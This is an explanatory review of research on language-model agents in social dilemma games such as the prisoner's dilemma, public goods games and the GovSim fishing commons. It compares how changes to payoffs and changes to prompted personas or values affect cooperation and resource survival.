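# Payoffs versus instructed values in simulations with language-model agents

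## What is being compared, and how do these simulations work?

A language-model agent is a language model that a program prompts repeatedly to choose actions, usually with a record of earlier rounds in the prompt. Researchers place these agents in games that economists use to study cooperation among people, and measure how often the agents give up some of their own payoff to help the group. Some experiments change the payoffs for cooperating, while others change what the agents are supposed to value by adding a character description, a moral instruction or a written rule to the prompt.

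An early experiment put both kinds of influence in a single prompt. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) began a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with "You are a helpful and cooperative individual who values teamwork". The prompt then described six rounds of investment choices with a partner and gave the agent a goal: "The object is to earn as much money as possible." Under the payoffs listed next, each player would earn $5 if both picked Project Two and $3 if both picked Project One. If only one picked Project One, that player would earn $7 and the other would earn nothing.

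In any single round Project One earns more, whatever the partner does. Yet agents with cooperative descriptions like this one made the cooperative choice in 62% of rounds on average, compared with 41% for agents with selfish descriptions and 56% for a control group with a neutral description or none. The role line clearly affected the agents' choices, but it cannot explain most of the cooperation, because the control group cooperated almost as often without it. To measure how much of an agent's conduct comes from the payoffs and how much from the values in its prompt, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other constant, which is harder than it sounds.

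### Three games

The investment task is a prisoner's dilemma under another name. Two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and four letters stand for what a player can earn: T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play experimenters often add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. With the amounts above, one player earns:

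| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = $5 | S = $0 |
| **Defect** | T = $7 | P = $3 |

An agent earns $2 more by defecting if the other agent cooperates, and $3 more if the other agent defects. But if both defect, each earns $3, while each would have earned $5 if both had cooperated. A situation where each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does, is called a social dilemma.

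The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Each of N players starts with an endowment E and decides how much of it, cᵢ, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor a and divides the result equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, write the payoff of player i as

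E − cᵢ + a·Σcⱼ/N, with 1 < a < N,

where Σcⱼ is the sum of all contributions. Take four players with 20 tokens each and a = 2. A contributed token becomes two tokens for the group, of which the giver gets back half a token. If all four contribute everything, the pool of 80 doubles to 160 and each player receives 40. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool of 60 doubles to 120, each contributor receives 30, and the free-rider has 30 plus the original 20. The limits on a create the tension: above 1, the group profits from every contribution; below N, the giver loses by it.

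In a common-pool resource game, choices in one round affect later rounds. The players harvest from a shared stock, such as fish in a lake or trees in a forest, that regrows but can be exhausted by overuse. GovSim, a widely reused simulation, is one such game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each agent harvests either with restraint or intensively, which yields twice as much. With four agents and a full stock of 16 units, a restrained agent takes 2 and an intensive one takes 4. If all four show restraint, 8 units remain and regrow to 16. If one harvests intensively, 6 units remain and regrow to only 13.5, so a restrained harvest falls from 2 to about 1.7 in the next round. The agent that took 4 keeps all of the extra harvest but bears only a quarter of the later shortage. If all four harvest intensively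 at full stock, nothing is left to regrow and the resource is permanently lost. The paper cites a similar real case, in which crawlers competing to download training data for language models overloaded small code-hosting sites and knocked some of them offline.

### Nash equilibrium

Game theorists describe where such incentives lead with the notion of a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices from which no single player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, a combination of actions a* is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative action aᵢ,

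uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ*),

where uᵢ is the player's payoff and a₋ᵢ* stands for what all the others do. (The letter a here means an action, and has nothing to do with the multiplier in the public goods game.)

Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test, because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from $3 to nothing. Mutual cooperation fails it, because either player could switch and go from $5 to $7. In the four-player public goods game, a player who contributes 20 tokens when nobody else contributes ends up with 10 instead of 20, so everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. The equilibrium is a prediction about players who care only about their payoffs, not a recommendation. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, therefore use it as a diagnostic. If a group of agents reaches the equilibrium,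 its behaviour fits the incentives, whether or not anyone would want the result.

Repetition complicates the prediction. If the players know which round is last, defection is the equilibrium in that round, and a perfectly calculating pair, reasoning backwards, would defect in every earlier round too. If the end is uncertain, cooperation can be an equilibrium, because a player can answer a defection by defecting in later rounds. The best strategy also depends on the partner. In Phelps and Russell's simulations, the partner was a script, which in one condition played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's previous move. Against that script, six defections earn $22, six acts of cooperation earn $30, and five acts of cooperation followed by a defection earn $32, the most possible. A high cooperation rate in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence that an agent has set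 its payoffs aside, since it may have cooperated to increase them.

### One round, step by step

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the prompt must include any information about earlier rounds that the agent needs. At the start of each round, a script writes a prompt describing the setting, the rules and payoffs, any persona the experiment uses, and some account of earlier rounds. The model generates a reply, often a few sentences of reasoning followed by a choice in a fixed format. Once the script has extracted a choice from every agent's reply, it computes the payoffs and includes the outcome in the next prompt. Agents usually receive their prompts one after another, but their moves count as simultaneous because no prompt contains the other agents' choices for the current round.

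The account of earlier rounds is the agent's memory, and its form varies by study. Phelps and Russell kept the whole conversation in the prompt and added the partner's choice and both players' earnings after each round. Backmann and colleagues gave their agents a record of the past three rounds and the agents' own written reflections on them. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent the rules, its current wealth and feedback on the last round. They then asked for its reasoning, a prediction of the others' average contribution, and its own contribution. Every three rounds the agent also summarized its recent reasoning, and the summary went into later prompts.

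When a reply contains no recognisable choice, the script still has to record a move. Two studies record a defection, which can lower the measured cooperation rate but cannot raise it. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) retried once before doing so. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) allowed two further attempts and capped such cases at 2% of decisions.

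Willis and colleagues had each model describe a strategy in words once and then translate it into computer code, which played all the rounds. This makes groups of hundreds practical and lets a person inspect the strategy before it runs. But unlike in the loop, the model itself never responds to an outcome.

### Four things an experimenter can change

Payoffs are the most obvious possible influence on the agents' choices. In the four-player public goods game, raising the multiplier from 2 to 3 lifts the giver's return on a token from 0.5 to 0.75, so the giver loses 0.25 per token instead of 0.5. At a multiplier of 5, the return is 1.25, and the dilemma disappears because each player gains by contributing.

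An experimenter can also leave the payoffs alone and change what the agents learn about them. Manoranjan and Gaikwad built environmental policy games for an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, each with two possible actions, so there were sixteen joint outcomes. In some conditions the prompt contained the full table of payoffs, and in others it contained only a story from which the agent had to infer them. Han and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with penalties and multiplied every penalty by the same number, from 0.01 up to 1,000. This changes the figures in the prompt but leaves the game the same in game-theoretic terms, because multiplying all the penalties by a positive constant does not change which choice is better.

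The third kind of change is to values and personas. A persona is text that gives the agent an identity or character. It can be as short as "You are cooperative", which Han and colleagues used, or as long as a paragraph on a stakeholder's motives. Instructed values are the aims or commitments in the prompt, with or without a character. Willis and colleagues asked for strategies under a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude and used four synonyms for each, so that no result would depend on a single word.

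Studies can also vary the institution, meaning the rules around the game, such as who may observe whom, who may punish and who may sign a contract. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied which agents could see which others' past moves and kept the payoffs and the rest of the prompt fixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could punish or reward one another after a round of a public goods game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repeated play, reputation records, mediators that an agent can let decide for it, and contracts that attach payments to actions.

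These categories overlap in the case of sanctions, which are penalties that lower an agent's payoff after it breaks a rule. A sanction belongs to the institution but works through the payoffs. In the four-player game, a fine of 0.6 tokens for every token withheld would turn the giver's loss of 0.5 into a gain of 0.1. Without the fine, the same rule changes no payoffs and only adds a sentence to the prompt, so it is closer to an instructed value.

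### Reading the results

Most of the studies report a cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which agents take the action that helps the group but lowers their own payoff. In public goods games, the usual equivalent is the average share of their endowment that agents contribute. Differences between rates are in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is ten points, although the rate has grown by a quarter.

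A factorial design tests every combination of two or more changes. Manoranjan and Gaikwad used the simplest possible version, with four conditions in which the persona was present or absent and the payoff table was visible or hidden. Hu and colleagues combined four factors into 36 conditions and ran each three times. Unlike separate experiments, a factorial design can reveal an interaction, which is how much the effect of one change depends on whether another is present. Suppose that showing the payoff table lowered cooperation by 40 points in agents without a persona and by 5 points in agents with one. The interaction would be 35 points, so no single figure for the effect of payoffs would describe both groups.

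Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread between individual runs. By rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agents facing an opponent that always cooperated earned 1.46 points more per round when the same persona was written as a table rather than a bullet list. The d was 2.30, which implies a typical spread between runs of only about 0.6 points. Because language models can behave almost identically from run to run, a modest difference can produce a very large d. This is one of several obstacles to comparing the sizes of the effects of payoffs and instructed values.

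### Payoffs that arrive as text

In most of these experiments, researchers do not train the model during the game, so its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, stay fixed. The agent cannot spend the $7, and earning it can make the model more likely to defect next time only through the sentence that reports the earnings.

Payoffs can also affect a model through training, which changes its weights directly instead of relying on the prompt to influence its choices. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had open-weight models play social dilemmas, then used reinforcement learning to make moves more likely when they had earned an agent more than it earned in comparable games. The models tended to cooperate at first, but after standard training in which each agent learned only from its own rewards, they earned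 the payoffs of mutual greed in all three games tested.

For an untrained agent, then, comparing "incentives" with "words" partly means comparing two kinds of words. The payoffs can guide a choice only if something makes the agent treat them as worth pursuing, and that is often another instruction. Phelps and Russell told their agents to earn as much as possible, Han and colleagues told theirs to minimise the total penalty, and Manoranjan and Gaikwad told agents without a persona to act strategically. Backmann and colleagues gave no explicit goal, so any influence the payoffs had depended on habits from the model's earlier training. According to Han and colleagues, theory predicts that rescaling changes nothing only if the stated penalties are all that matters to the agent and its choices do not depend on how the numbers are written.

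Wording can also affect behaviour as much as any incentive. In a prisoner's dilemma between two GPT-5.2 agents, Ye and colleagues rewrote a payoff-maximising persona from plain prose into a bullet list with the same meaning, and cooperation fell by 76 percentage points. The format made a difference of only about one point in DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing a payoff table also changes some text, so the text may cause part of the measured effect.

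Still, the two sorts of words differ in that the simulation enforces payoffs but not personas. In the game of Hu and colleagues, an agent can contribute only what it earned in the previous round, and in some conditions of Backmann and colleagues' experiment, a payoff below a threshold ended the run. An agent that acts against its persona loses nothing by doing so. The difference is clearest in a common-pool game, where a stock that the agents have exhausted stays exhausted even if their prompts told them to cooperate.

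## What did the GovSim commons experiments change, and what kept the resource alive?

In GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), a group of agents must keep a shared resource from running out for a year. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran it with the leading language models of the time. They varied whether the agents could talk, what was pointed out to them in the prompt and who belonged to the group, but barely changed the payoffs. Later studies added stated relationships, elected leaders and laws written by the agents. Until 2026, the GovSim experiments therefore gave far more evidence about what sustains a resource under fixed payoffs than about the effects of changing them.

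### A month at the lake

Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. At the start of each month, every agent reads the rules, the current stock and its memories, then privately chooses how much to catch. The program removes all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish ton by ton at random until none are left. A moderator, the village mayor in the fishing story, announces what each agent caught, and the agents talk freely in a group chat. Each agent notes what it wants to remember for later months. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake has collapsed and nobody can fish again. Otherwise the run ends after twelve months.

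Piatti and colleagues told the agents in the prompt that a ton of fish earns $1,000 and that they should aim for the best possible income over many months, not just the current one. They worded the instructions to avoid pushing the agents towards greed or cooperation, but the prompt still gives the agents a selfish, far-sighted aim.

Two other stories use the same numbers. In the pasture story, shepherds decide how many flocks to send onto 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare. In the pollution story, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets they produce pollutes 1% of the water. The grass and the clean water double each month, as the fish do.

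### What restraint pays

The sustainability threshold is the most that the group can take in a month without leaving a smaller stock for the next one. If h(t) is the stock in month t and g is the growth factor, the threshold is

f(t) = the largest x for which g·(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t).

Because the stock doubles, g is 2 and the threshold is half the stock. For a full lake, the threshold is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent.

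If every agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, and each agent catches 120 tons over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons on average and nothing afterwards. Slight overfishing reduces the year's catch almost as much. At 12 tons each, the agents take 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. They take another 60 in the second month, and the remaining 20 grow to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 tons but get only 40, which empties the lake and leaves each agent with 32 tons for the year.

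A selfish agent also has good reason to hold back. Suppose the other four always take 10 tons each. The fifth could take the remaining 60 tons immediately, but it would catch twice as much by taking 10 tons a month all year. If it knew that the twelfth month was the last, it would do best by taking 10 tons for eleven months and then 60, for a total of 170. The fishing rules mention no last month, so even this incentive to overfish is weak. Piatti and colleagues also note that an agent that cares only about its own long-term reward must still balance this month's catch against future ones.

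A collapse may therefore result from miscalculation or distrust rather than bad values. If the other four agents each ask for 100 tons, the lake will be empty at the end of the month whatever the fifth one does, so the fifth does best to ask for 100 too. Emptying the lake at once is thus a Nash equilibrium, even though it leaves everyone with a sixth of what they could have had. A healthy lake doesn't prove that the agents had good values either, just as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't.

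Most GovSim studies report survival time (the number of months the stock stays above 5) and survival rate (the share of runs that last all twelve months). Efficiency is the group's total catch as a percentage of the 600 tons it could have taken sustainably. Over-usage is the share of harvests above the sustainable level.

### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each story, for fifteen runs per model. Eight of the thirteen models in their main comparison did not reach the twelfth month in a single run, and most of those emptied the stock in the first month. The other five had these results:

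| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Overall survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |

These are old models, so the overall rates are now mainly of historical interest. The differences between the columns are more interesting because the payoffs cannot explain them. GPT-4-turbo always sustained the fishery and never the pasture, though the arithmetic was identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only one quantity, while a shepherd has to think about both sheep and grass. This explanation fits GPT-4-turbo's results but not those of Claude 3 Opus, which did better with the pasture.

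Survival also doesn't measure how well the agents used the stock. GPT-4o agents kept the fish from dying out in every fishing run, but they caught only 71 tons each, compared with 109 for GPT-4-turbo agents, because they took less than they safely could.

A year later, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with eight of the original models. It was limited to three runs per setup, but the same models passed and failed as in the original study. Among the newly added models, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish stock in every run and caught 119 of a possible 120 tons per agent, while GPT-4o-mini wiped out the stock in the first month every time.

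Curvo and colleagues also wrote a fourth story, in which the agents share a house and have to clear out accumulating trash at a cost to themselves. They describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, but eight of eleven models, including GPT-4o-mini, survived all twelve months in every run, compared with three of twelve in the fishery. They suggest this is due to loss aversion, the tendency to take more trouble to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed that the agents discussed taking turns, as people do with household chores, which never happened in the fishery. A simpler explanation may be that some models tend to name large numbers, which would make them look public-spirited in the house, where large numbers help the group, and greedy in the fishery, where they harm it.

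### Working out the limit, and using it

To find out why most models failed, Piatti and colleagues gave each model short tests of 150 problems apiece. The best predictor of survival was whether a model chose a sustainable catch when it had no group to talk to. This accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. But that test is very close to the game, so the result does not explain much.

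In the fishing story, Llama-3-70B calculated the sustainable catch correctly in every problem that told it to assume equal catches, and in 76% of those that did not. When asked only how much it would fish, it chose a sustainable amount just 4% of the time, and in the simulation it emptied the lake in the first month of every run. It could do the calculation but evidently did not do it, or did not act on it, when deciding what to catch.

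The paper's most effective change to the prompt used universalization, the idea from moral philosophy that you judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. The researchers added a one-sentence warning to each agent's memory that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", with F replaced by the current limit per agent. Across the models and stories they tested, the warning raised average survival time by 4 months, each agent's total catch by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points. These averages leave out Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to rerun, and two combinations of model and story that already lasted the full year.

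The effect of the added sentence varied widely by model and scenario. With it, Llama-3-70B sustained both the fishery and the pollution scenario for twelve months instead of one, but still destroyed the pasture in the first month. Claude 3 Haiku also went from one month to twelve in the fishery, but only to about two in the pollution scenario. GPT-4o already sustained the fishery for the full twelve months without the sentence, but with it the agents stopped underfishing, and their average catch rose from 71 tons to 117. Curvo and colleagues found similar variation in their fishing runs. GPT-4o-mini went from one month to twelve and from 20 tons per agent to the maximum of 120, while DeepSeek-V3 barely changed because it was already near the maximum. With the two smallest Llama-2 models, the resource collapsed in the first month with or without the sentence.

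The universalization prompt is best classed as a change in what the agents know about their payoffs, since it altered neither the payoffs nor the stated goal. It gives the agents a fact about the lake, including a number they would otherwise have to work out, without telling them what they ought to do. Piatti and colleagues present universalization as a form of moral reasoning, but the experiment had no condition that supplied the number without the talk of "everyone", so it cannot separate the effect of the moral idea from that of the arithmetic help. Given how Llama-3-70B behaved, the help alone could plausibly account for much of the gain.

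Prompts can also change how agents reason without giving them a number. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with no discussion and no universalization sentence, and compared prompts that told agents how to reason. One prompt asked each agent to predict what the others would do and choose its best response. Another asked it to judge from the situation whether the group had to divide something up, and then to take its own share. Agents had the same information under both prompts, but total gain was 207 under the first and 400 under the second. Yuan and colleagues argue that prediction helps little among copies of one model, because an agent that imagines its neighbour only repeats its own reasoning.

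### Does talking help?

Piatti and colleagues (2024) call communication critical to cooperation. They tested this by removing the discussion phase for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Over-usage rose by 22%, a clear effect, but survival time fell by only about a month on average, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

The average also hides cases where removing discussion had opposite effects. In the lake scenario, none of the four models survived for less time without discussion, and Qwen-110B survived longer, for 10.2 months instead of 6.6. In the pollution scenario, removing discussion cut GPT-4o's survival time from 9.2 months to 2.4 but raised Claude 3 Opus's from 1 to 3.8. Discussion therefore limited individual harvests more reliably than it preserved the shared resource.

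When the agents could talk, more than half of their remarks were negotiation, and in most conversations they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Only about one remark in a hundred excused a large catch or threatened a punishment. Threats could only be verbal because the game had no fines and no way to exclude anyone, so an agent that broke an agreed limit kept its fish.

### Newcomers and mixed groups

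Only one experiment in the original paper, the greedy newcomer, clearly changed what the agents were supposed to value. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them. According to its prompt, the newcomer wanted to expand its business, did not care whether any fish were left and was willing to break rules for money. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, average survival time from 9.3 months to 6.6, and each agent's average catch from 66 units to 35. Equality, which is 100 when all agents catch the same amount, fell from 94 to 72.

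With the newcomer, three fewer of the fifteen runs survived. All five fishing runs still survived, while all ten runs in the other two stories failed. The original four agents' prompts also changed, and now included a statement that they cared about their village and its people. If this made them more forgiving or more careful, the figures understate the harm the newcomer would have done to a group without that instruction.

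In one fishing run that Piatti and colleagues describe, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it after the others explained the local limit. This is only one example, but it is notable because the newcomer's instructions gave it no reason to care about the limit. It may have cut back because an empty lake would earn it nothing, a reason that should matter even to a greedy agent.

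Curvo and colleagues also changed the membership, but by mixing models that had succeeded with one that had failed, without telling any agent to be greedy. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent kept the lake alive for twelve months in all three runs. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month but then accepted the limit that the others proposed. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in one of three runs. With two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed after a month. The agents can talk only after their first harvest, so persuasion comes too late if enough of them overfish at the start.

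### Telling agents how they feel about each other

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept the lake and its payoffs unchanged but added relationships between agents to the prompts. Every pair of agents received a score of 1 or −1 for attitude, trust or influence. An attitude score of 1 meant kindness and affection, and −1 meant hostility and resentment. The prompts included an instruction to take these scores into account in every decision. The study used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, with five runs per condition.

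The researchers compared groups of three agents whose relations were all friendly with groups whose relations were all hostile, using a 100-point composite score that gives most weight to survival and low over-usage. With GPT-4.1 agents, friendly groups scored 81 to 82 points higher than hostile ones for all three types of relation. Across the four models and three types, the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay wholly above zero in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two uncertain results both came from Qwen-3-32B, and in one of them the friendly groups scored 21 points lower.

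Most of the 80-point gap between friendly and hostile prompts may come from the harm that hostile wording does. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 agents with friendly relations did about as well as agents whose prompts did not mention relations. Llama-3.3-70B gained as much as 41 points over that baseline in one arrangement, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes gained and sometimes lost. Stating that all relations were neutral made results worse in eleven of twelve comparisons among groups of three, so Shen and colleagues advise against treating a neutral statement as equivalent to no statement. The choice of baseline therefore matters a good deal when measuring the effect of instructed values, because friendly prompts can score far above hostile ones and still barely differ from prompts that don't mention relations.

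### Leaders and laws

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to the lake scenario in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Each month, candidates proposed harvesting policies and the agents elected one candidate. The winner's policy went into the prompts and the winner opened the discussion, but every agent still chose its own catch. The researchers also had the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling, so in the worst months the stock barely grew.

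Elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6% and the group's welfare by 55.4%. Adding a leader kept the payoffs for a given catch the same but changed the instructed values. Ordinary voters had neutral personas, while the candidates' personas ranged from competitive to altruistic, and voters most often chose candidates whose personas favoured the group. The improvement therefore reflects both the election and a leader who was often instructed to care about everyone. Faulkner and colleagues also compared elected leaders with fixed ones and found that elections gave the best results, which suggests that the personas don't fully explain the improvement.

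*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim gives all agents the same role and the same right to harvest. None of these experiments changed that right. The paper's own simulation gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents change the rules themselves. In this version, GovSim-SelfGovern, an agent can propose one law per month as a short computer program. The law may cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the game. The simulation tests each proposal on a copy of the current state and shows the voters a summary and the immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every month from then on, whereas any agent can ignore an agreement made in the group chat.

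Each agent also needs to eat 7 tons a month, from its catch or its savings, and an agent that falls short leaves the game for good. Rehm used three lakes, one of which is abundant and always holds up to 100 tons. The other two shrink over the first months, and the poorer one ends up with a sustainable catch too small to feed five agents. The main outcome was intact survival, which required the group to last all twelve months without anyone starving. An agent removed by law did not count as starved. Groups without laws could still talk. Each figure below comes from 40 runs, five with each of eight models.

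| Lake | Final sustainable catch (tons) | Needed by five agents (tons) | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Self-government raised intact survival by 22.5 points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when they were scarce. The gain under abundance was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correction for the six tests Rehm ran (p = 0.211).

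Newer models varied in how well they managed an ordinary lake without laws. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five abundant runs, with equal catches that averaged exactly the 7 tons each agent needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in three. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished every month and destroyed the lake in less than three months on average, although it succeeded in four of five runs with laws. Mistral Large 3's agents never took more than the lake could replace, and the fish survived every run, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still alive at the end because the others had caught too little to live on. In the original GovSim, such low catches would have reduced the agents' income, but the runs would still have counted as survival.

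Under fatal scarcity, five agents could not live on sustainable catches alone. They had to draw on savings from the early months or reduce their number. The agents drafted laws to reduce their number by exiling members, but voted them down. Across all three lakes, laws whose preview named someone to be removed made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. The wording of the ballot had a large effect. When Rehm put variants of one law to a vote, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the agent to be removed and 55% if the removal would happen only in a later month.

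In a separate experiment under fatal scarcity, Rehm kept the voting procedure the same but gave the community a reserve of 100 tons at the start. Intact survival rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five agents lived to the end. The monthly shortfall at the final level is 7 tons, so a well-managed reserve could have covered the entire year. Most groups still failed because the reserve could be used only if the agents passed a law to distribute it. Extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, also produced 27.5% survival without any extra fish, but all of those successes involved removing members.

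Finally, Rehm held one exile law constant and asked agents to vote on it under different levels of scarcity, sometimes with a short note added to the prompt. Without a note, agents approved their own removal 4% of the time when fish were abundant and 34% under fatal scarcity. Under fatal scarcity, a note about duty to the community raised approval to 91%, and a note telling agents to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5%. Under abundance, the notes made almost no difference, with all approval rates within 9 points of each other. The agents were voting on a prepared situation and did not experience the result, but their votes still show an interaction between notes and scarcity, which a factorial design can detect. The same duty note changed approval by a few points or by more than 50, depending on whether the agents' sacrifice would save anyone.

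## Do agents respond to the payoffs themselves or to how they are written?

The GovSim experiments barely changed the payoffs, so they offer little evidence of how agents respond to such changes. Other researchers have kept the instructions fixed and changed what each action earns. Some of these changes alter the incentive to cooperate, for example by raising the return on a contribution, while others alter only the figures in the prompt and leave the incentive the same. An agent that followed the payoffs themselves would change its behaviour when the incentive changed, but not when only the figures did. Three models did roughly that in one recent experiment, but in the largest test of rewritten payoffs all five models changed their behaviour.

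### Raising the return on cooperation

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) varied the multiplier in a public goods game. Groups of three agents, all running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large, played ten rounds, and in each round an agent either contributed 10 units or kept them. At multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, a contributor got back 3.7, 6.7 and 9.7 of its 10 units. Cooperation rose with the multiplier in all three models, with both English and Vietnamese prompts.

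The agents seem to have weighed their own loss against the group's gain, and contributed more as the loss shrank. Selfish calculation can't explain this increase, because even at a multiplier of 2.9 a contributor loses 0.3 units, so contributing nothing is the Nash equilibrium of a single round in all three versions. Agents with a selfish persona contributed at most about 2% of the time, so most of the increase must have come from agents with a cooperative one.

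Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found a much weaker response in Village Commons, a game where six agents receive 20 tokens a round. They used multipliers of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, and of the three settings they varied in this game, the multiplier had the least effect on how much the tested agent withheld. But they also changed the incentive much less. With six players, the loss on each contributed token fell only from 0.80 to 0.70, whereas in the three-player game it fell from 0.63 to 0.03, so the results don't conflict.

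In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) raised the benefit of cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Recent models almost always defect in this game, so the researchers also told each agent how similar the other's reasoning was to its own, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

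Many models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that the other agent would otherwise defect. With a similarity of s, cooperating then earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when similarity is above 50%. If each agent receives 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, mutual cooperation earns each agent 5 points, cooperating earns 5s on average, and the threshold falls to 20%.

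The models' behaviour shifted in the direction this calculation predicts. With the smaller benefits, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B cooperated every time only after the similarity score reached 60% to 80%. With the larger benefits, they cooperated almost every time once it reached 10% to 30%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also began to cooperate at lower scores, but still stopped as the score approached 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score under every set of payoffs. It could still have taken the payoffs into account, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting earns more for any fixed choice by the other agent. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning or the reasoning behind the calculation is correct.

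### A reserve that regrows more slowly

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, kept the prompt and the demand for electricity fixed and changed only how fast a shared energy reserve regrew. Four copies of one model each managed electricity for a user who had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. An agent could store its surplus, give some of it to the reserve, cut its consumption or draw on the reserve. The prompt included an instruction to keep the agent's own electricity service going for as long as the run lasted, and a warning that heavy use of the reserve could reduce later supply for the whole group. The agents could not communicate and did not know the run would last 24 rounds.

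The reserve holds 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full. In each round it regrows by

r·S·(1 − S/60),

where S is the stock and r is the regrowth rate. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full, and slows to nothing as it empties. After using their own surplus, the four agents together need 11 kWh a round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured the reserve gap, the average percentage by which the reserve ended each round below its fastest-growing level. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

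| Fastest possible regrowth (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

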